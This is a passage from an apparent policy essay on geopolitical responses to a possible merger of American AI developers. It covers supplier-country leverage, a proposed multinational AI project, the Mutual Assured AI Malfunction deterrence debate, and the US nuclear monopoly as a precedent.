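**The countries that host chip suppliers** could make a stronger threat. The Netherlands could stop ASML from exporting its machines and perhaps from servicing those already in use. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could hold back chips, memory and materials. No American developer could replace all of these quickly. But data centres already running would stay in operation, so the damage would take months or years to build up. Each country is also vulnerable. ASML relies on American parts, and Taiwan relies on American support against China. In practice,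 the United States has mostly been the one applying pressure. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government didn't renew ASML's licence to ship its most advanced machine to China.

These countries are more likely to use their position to bargain for a place in the combination. William MacAskill's plan for an international project would give most of them one. If these countries joined, those left outside would lose their most useful potential allies.

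### Could the middle powers build their own?

In a November 2025 blueprint from Oxford for a multinational AI project, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries pool their efforts before a few developers shut them out. They call the likely members "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some compute but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can buy closed models, which their owner may withdraw. It can use open-weight models, which lag behind the best and may no longer be released if governments come to see them as too dangerous. It can pay for a national champion, at great expense and probably without catching up. Or it can join other countries in a project and share its costs and control.

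Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. They start from the estimated cost of xAI's Grok 4 and assume costs grow 2.4-fold a year, as they did from 2016 to 2024. Several rich countries could easily afford such a training run together. The EU has already committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including five sites that are each supposed to have at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027.

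These projections look low. They leave out salaries, and a developer needs many experiments and several large runs to stay at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues mention that Amodei expected single runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, while their own trend gives about $1.1 billion. At its spending rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would use up €20 billion on computing and infrastructure in a little over a year.

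They also claim that the talent is available, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left those countries long ago, such as a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California, and highly cited researchers don't always know how to train a frontier model. Bringing researchers home would take high salaries and a project that looked likely to succeed.

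The project would also depend on chips designed by American companies, as the blueprint acknowledges in its notes, so the US government could slow the project or stop its growth. A government trying to shut others out would have an obvious reason to do this, although the suppliers of chipmaking machines and memory might belong to the project and could retaliate.

Still, the project would be worth having even if it didn't match the leaders. With a tenth of the leaders' compute and no access to their models, it might be about a year behind. A year-old model that nobody could withdraw would keep hospitals and ministries running, and it would limit what a monopolist could charge. Abecassis and colleagues add that a single government could decide to withhold AI from everyone else more easily than several governments with different interests could agree to do so.

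### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

A government that expected to lose everything might sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than wait to build its own AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that countries would do this to any rival that seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI and now leads Meta's AI work. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

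Rival governments would fear that a country with the only superintelligence might develop weapons that made their nuclear forces useless. That country could promise not to, but as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an American promise would not make Russia feel safe. Rivals could try to stop the project, since frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide and supply chains that are easy to disrupt. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as military strikes. If every government expects this response, none should think a bid for dominance would succeed.

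According to this argument, merging the American developers to secure a permanent lead would be one of the most dangerous things the United States could do. Rivals would see a single national project as a bid for dominance even if its managers wanted it for safety, and they would have fewer places to attack.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in an important way. A nuclear power deters attacks because it can hit back afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. A country that could otherwise stay safe by waiting gains from attacking only if the prize is worth more than

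(I + (1 − π)D)/π

If π is 10%, D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth more than 910, or more than 1,810 if retaliation would do twice the damage. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, nobody can retaliate against a winner that controls its AI. If the winner loses control, the disaster hits everyone, including countries that held back. The threat of punishment afterwards therefore doesn't work and waiting is no longer safe, so rivals would have to act before the race is over.

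But the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined country. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, objected that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having rivals destroy it. If a country thinks it has only a 10% chance of finishing despite sabotage, and the attempt costs 5% of what winning is worth, it still gains on average by trying. To deter it, rivals would need sabotage that was almost certain to succeed, or they would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project.

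Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race. That country would have to spend money protecting its project instead of improving its AI, and other countries would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly predicts that deterrence would slow progress but not stop it permanently. It adds that deterrence could become more dangerous over time, because if projects learned to protect themselves from cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles. This conflicts with the safety case for merging, since the security that protects a model's weights from theft may also leave a frightened rival with only violent options.

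The most serious difficulty is knowing when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that governments can count chips and data centres but can't easily see a new algorithm. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, although China's AI industry was already one of their main concerns. Progress might also come too fast for spies to report it, or from one of a dozen laboratories that nobody was watching closely.

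Even good spies could raise more false alarms than true ones if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is close to dominance. Spies detect this 90% of the time, but they also raise the alarm in 10% of the years when no rival is close. About two in three alarms would then be false, and acting on a false one could start a needless war.

A merger would make it easier for governments to spy on AI developers, because they could concentrate on a single project. It would also make them more suspicious of what they found.

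*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, adds that the limits on AI development are unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could reliably stop progress. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting one such limit at AI systems doing research entirely by themselves. They argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits, pointing out that no country has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a military response. But a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, while a developer might drift into fully automated research over several months without anyone deciding to cross a line.

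*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and a co-author, raises a different doubt, which Hendrycks and Khoja also discuss. The United States and China are only months apart in AI, so perhaps neither can get far enough ahead to justify an attack. The reply is that self-improving AI could turn those months into a decisive lead. Nobody knows whether it could, but a government that believed so might attack.

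MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning than as a plan for stability. Even MIRI agrees that countries can't be expected to do nothing while a rival gains complete dominance. The side that wants to merge would have to persuade its rivals that it wasn't trying to dominate them, probably by letting them inspect the project or own part of it.

### What happened when one country had the bomb

The closest precedent for a monopoly on a decisive technology is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which began with the first test in July 1945. Two allies, Britain and Canada, had helped build the bomb, but in August 1946 Congress passed a law that cut even them off from most nuclear information.

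By then the United States had also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones before the controls were set up. Neither side would act first and trust the other to follow, and the plan failed.

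The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. A Central Intelligence Agency report dated 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

| Country | First test | Years after the United States | An important source of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | Spies in the Manhattan Project |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | Scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project |
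| France | 1960 | 15 | Mostly its own research |
| China | 1964 | 19 | Soviet assistance until about 1960 |
| India | 1974 | 29 | A research reactor from Canada |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 53 | Centrifuge designs stolen in the Netherlands |
| North Korea | 2006 | 61 | A reactor similar to a published British design |

Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons too, though it has never confirmed this. Theft, former colleagues, foreign aid and publications helped spread the bomb, much as they now help spread AI.

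The four-year monopoly also gave the United States less power than one might expect. In mid-1946 it had only about nine bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly recall that some people in the West suggested attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own. The United States never did. Having a decisive weapon first was not enough, because American leaders would also have had to be willing to use it against a recent ally.

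A later attempt at exclusion worked much better. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2023 only nine did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is part of the reason. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections. In return, they received access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament.

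The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most of the countries it barred from having nuclear weapons agreed to it. Many of those countries also had American or Soviet protection. A merger of American AI developers would look much more like the situation in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was working hard to catch up.

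AI chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium because they are hard to make and possible to track. But they are harder to restrict because ordinary businesses all over the world use them, while most countries have no everyday need for weapons-grade uranium. A model's weights are also much easier to copy than a bomb once someone has them. American planes detected the first Soviet nuclear test by picking up radioactive dust over the Pacific, but a successful training run releases nothing similar into the air.

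The most important difference between nuclear weapons and advanced AI is economic. Germany and Japan gave up nuclear weapons and still grew rich, but a country that gave up advanced AI might fall behind in almost every industry. It would therefore want much more in return than the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered, and it would have more reason to break the agreement later.
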